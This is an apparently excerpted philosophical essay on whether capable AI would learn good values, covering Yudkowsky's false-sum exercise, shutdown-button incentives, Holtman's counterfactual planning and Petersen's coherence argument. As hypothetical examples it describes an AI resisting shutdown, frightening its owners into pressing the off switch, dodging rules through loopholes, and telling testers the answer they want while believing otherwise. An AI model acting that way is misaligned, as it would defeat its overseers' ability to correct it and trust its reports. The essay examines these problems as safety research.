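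An agent that lacks a concept usually makes worse predictions. Someone who gives £10 to a charity may call the police if a thief takes £10 from her purse. A machine without a concept of consent would see the same loss in both cases and expect the same reaction. It would make similar mistakes about medical treatment, contracts and borrowed cars. Loosemore therefore has good grounds to think that a highly capable machine would acquire the concept. But it would acquire the concept as a tool for prediction, and could still have an objective that ignores consent.

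Loosemore's position is strongest if the machine uses the same representation of happiness to predict people and to rank outcomes. A flaw in that representation will then harm both its predictions and its choices, and training that improves the predictions will also improve the choices. Hibbard probably had something close to this in mind.

The protection has limits, however. In Hibbard's original design, engineers copied the smile detector into the machine and fixed it there, so later learning could not change it. His 2004 revision let the detector keep learning from people's agreement, but training would still correct only the errors that came up. A representation could correctly classify every person the machine had met and still count a molecular smiley face as happy.

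It is an open question how much language models share between prediction and choice. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but he points out that language models learn such concepts early, from human text, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives. The machine in Yudkowsky's story, by contrast, got its objective while it was still too simple to understand people. Emergent misalignment is a reason for caution, since it changed models' conduct far more than the clarity of their answers.

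Carlsmith also doubts that an AI's concept has to match the human one exactly. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such an AI might still behave honestly whenever it mattered, much as two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases. A small mismatch is more dangerous in something the AI maximizes, because the AI then searches for cases where the two concepts differ.

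### Why a machine would not believe 222 + 222 = 555

Yudkowsky also thinks the parts of a capable mind are closely connected, but he uses this idea to argue that safe machines are hard to build. He once asked people why it would be hard to make an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-level ability) that believed 222 + 222 = 555. So many disliked the question that he gave up on the exercise.

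One later answer was that the machine would discover the error by counting, as the agent with the beads could. It would also look for patterns and notice that four lots of 111 make 444, even though two lots of 222 supposedly make 555. The designers would have to protect the false sum from whatever process normally corrects the machine's mistakes, and then keep that process from removing the protection.

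Another answer was that the machine would find a way around the sum. Addition is so useful that a machine with a damaged version would define a new operation that gave the ordinary results. It could also keep the damaged version and multiply everything by four first:

- 4 × 222 = 888
- 888 + 888 = 1,776
- 1,776 ÷ 4 = 444

The false sum concerns only 222 + 222, so it never comes up. If the designers blocked this method, the machine could multiply by five instead.

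The machine might also conclude that people want to hear 555 when they ask this question. It would then pass every test its designers gave it, but still believe the answer is 444 and use 444 in its plans.

All these answers depend on the machine often needing the correct sum and being able to notice that something is wrong. They are convincing for arithmetic, where even the simplest derivation leads from the false sum to 0 = 1, but less so for a false claim that seldom affects anything. Language models kept many of the plausible falsehoods that researchers trained into them.

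### Accepting correction as a special case

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares the false sum to corrigibility, a safety feature developers want that would let them switch an AI off or change its objective. Almost any objective gives an AI a reason to resist this. If it wants to make as many titanium cubes as possible, it will make fewer after someone switches it off or gives it a different aim. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that plans well will work this out just as an AI that understands arithmetic well works out 444. Training it to make an exception for the off switch is like training it to say 555. The exception may hold in training, but he expects it to break when the AI faces problems very different from those it trained on.

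*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes attempts to build an exception for shutdown into an AI's objective. Suppose an AI scores 10 points for finishing a factory and has a 90 percent chance of success, so it expects 9 points. If someone presses a button, it scores points for shutting down cleanly instead. If a clean shutdown is worth 5 points, the AI will try to stop people from pressing the button. If that is worth 9 points, the AI has no preference at first. But if an accident then cuts its chance of finishing the factory to 30 percent, it expects only 3 points from carrying on, so it now wants someone to press the button and may frighten its owners into doing so.

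Some proposed repairs amount to making the AI certain that nobody will ever press the button. Such an AI can arrange to terrify its owners into pressing the button whenever the factory is about to fail. Since it is certain that they won't press it, it then wrongly concludes that the factory cannot fail. Loosemore expected errors to spread from one belief to another in roughly this way, but here the first error came from an attempt to make the AI safer.

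The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect, however, because the false sum is a belief that counting can refute, while willingness to be switched off is a preference. By Yudkowsky's own argument, failed predictions do not correct preferences. Carlsmith suggests that an AI could treat obedience as a person might treat a rule against lying. It would check each action against the rule and reject any that broke it. Such an AI could have entirely accurate beliefs about its off switch and still leave it alone. It would sometimes make fewer titanium cubes than it could have, but that would not be a contradiction.

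Carlsmith accepts that when a rule hinders an AI's goal, there is pressure to get around the rule. An AI that works hard towards an outcome will tend to find actions that the rule does not quite forbid. If the rule forbids touching the button, the AI might persuade everyone who knows where the button is to take a holiday. This resembles multiplying by four to avoid the false sum, and this part of Yudkowsky's comparison seems the most likely to be right.

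### Planning in a false world on purpose

Koen Holtman, who designs safety mechanisms for hypothetical advanced AI, has argued that if anyone knew how to build an AGI, it would be easy to make one that believed 222 + 222 = 555. His proposal, counterfactual planning, gives the agent two models of the world. The agent learns the first from evidence and keeps it as accurate as it can. The designers' program then copies this model with a deliberate change, and the agent chooses the action that would work best in the altered copy.

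The designers could build an off switch this way by altering the copy the agent plans with so that pressing the switch has no effect there. The learned model still describes the switch correctly, and every press the agent observes confirms it. But the agent plans as if the switch did nothing, so it has no reason to guard the switch or deceive the people near it. Evidence cannot correct the false belief, because the program makes the same change each time it copies the learned model.

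This design also avoids the mistake about the factory. The agent assigns the normal probability to someone pressing the switch and is wrong only about what would happen next.

Holtman's agent is therefore divided into compartments by design. It uses a true belief when it learns and a false one when it plans. The false belief never reaches the learned model, so it does not make the agent worse at learning about the world, but it can make some of the agent's plans worse. An agent that expects to keep working after someone presses its off switch may start a job that is dangerous to leave half finished. And since it thinks the switch is useless, it might sell its wiring as scrap copper for £5 unless the designers gave it some other reason not to.

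The proposal answers Yudkowsky's question only for machines whose designers can find and change the planning model. Nobody has yet found a clearly separate planning model in a large language model. Developers can train a language model to behave as if something false were true, but they then rely on training to keep the falsehood in the right place.

### From coherent goals to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen offers a more hopeful version of the idea that intelligence and good values go together. He starts from a machine whose designers want it to make as many paperclips as possible. Even this goal is vague, because the designers have not said whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left. They could not list every such case in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal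 was.

Petersen proposes that a machine could learn its final goal by using coherence as the standard for comparing goals. The machine would adjust its beliefs and possible goals until they fitted together as well as possible, treating none of them as beyond question. The proposal responds to the objection that learning a final goal seems impossible, because any standard the machine used to judge one goal better than another would seem to be its real goal.

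Petersen then argues that coherence would lead the machine to take other people's goals into account. He borrows an example from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Sharon Street about Hortense, a woman who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Hortense is working against her future self, and Petersen thinks a coherent agent would avoid this by cooperating with its future selves.

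Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor. Petersen argues that the machine is connected to its designers in the same way, so it should see them as predecessors whose goals help to settle its own. Their goals are in turn connected with those of other people. A machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning. It would at least work out that its designers wanted paperclips that somebody could use.

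The step from one's own successors to everyone else is the hardest to accept. A machine can know exactly what its designers wanted and give their wishes no weight, as the smile detector did. Petersen can answer that the smile detector already had a fixed objective, whereas his machine is still working out its objective. This difference is real, but it limits his conclusion to machines whose goals are still open. He accepts that the argument would not apply to a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as producing objects of a precise shape and alloy. He also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that someone could coherently aim to cause as much suffering as possible.

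Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, because the argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. Six independent claims that were each 82 percent likely would have about a 30 percent chance of all being true.

### Whether truths about value fit together

Loosemore and Petersen both expect a capable mind to notice when its values don't fit with the rest of what it thinks, and to correct them. Queloz gives a reason to doubt that this would work as well for values as it does for facts. He begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that true things form a connected web and lies don't fit into it. If so, a language model could use those connections to fill gaps and correct errors in the text it learned from.

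The philosopher Nicholas Rescher gives the example of a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single cross, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Suppose someone has a list of facts about the grid that omits the fact that the cross is not in the right-hand column. She can work this out if she knows that there is only one cross, that it is not in the top or bottom row, and that it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row. Facts about the world overlap like this all the time, so a mistake about one tends to conflict with others. A detective can expose several witnesses who have agreed on the same lie by finding where it conflicts with other facts.

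Queloz argues that values overlap much less. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, that they can conflict, and that no common measure settles every conflict. If a friend asks what you think of his dreadful painting, truthfulness is a reason to tell him and kindness is a reason not to. This conflict is not a sign of error, because both may be genuine values, whereas at least one of two conflicting beliefs about geography must be wrong. Nor could someone who had never heard of mercy work out its importance from what she knew about justice, in the way that she could work out the missing fact about the grid.

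If Queloz is right, a machine could have an excellent model of the world and a poor understanding of what matters, and checking for consistency would not reveal the problem. His view is also a problem for Petersen's, because a machine that forced conflicting values into a coherent system might have to discard some of them.

Value pluralism is controversial, however. Utilitarians believe that every apparent conflict between values can be settled by asking which action would do the most good overall, and Kantians hold that genuine moral duties never conflict. Queloz's argument is also about what is valuable, and a machine can learn what people value without settling that question. For example, whether your friend would rather hear the truth about his painting is an ordinary fact about him. What he has said before, how he took the last bad review and whether he asks again are all evidence of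 his preference, so a machine that got it wrong would have plenty of chances to discover the mistake.
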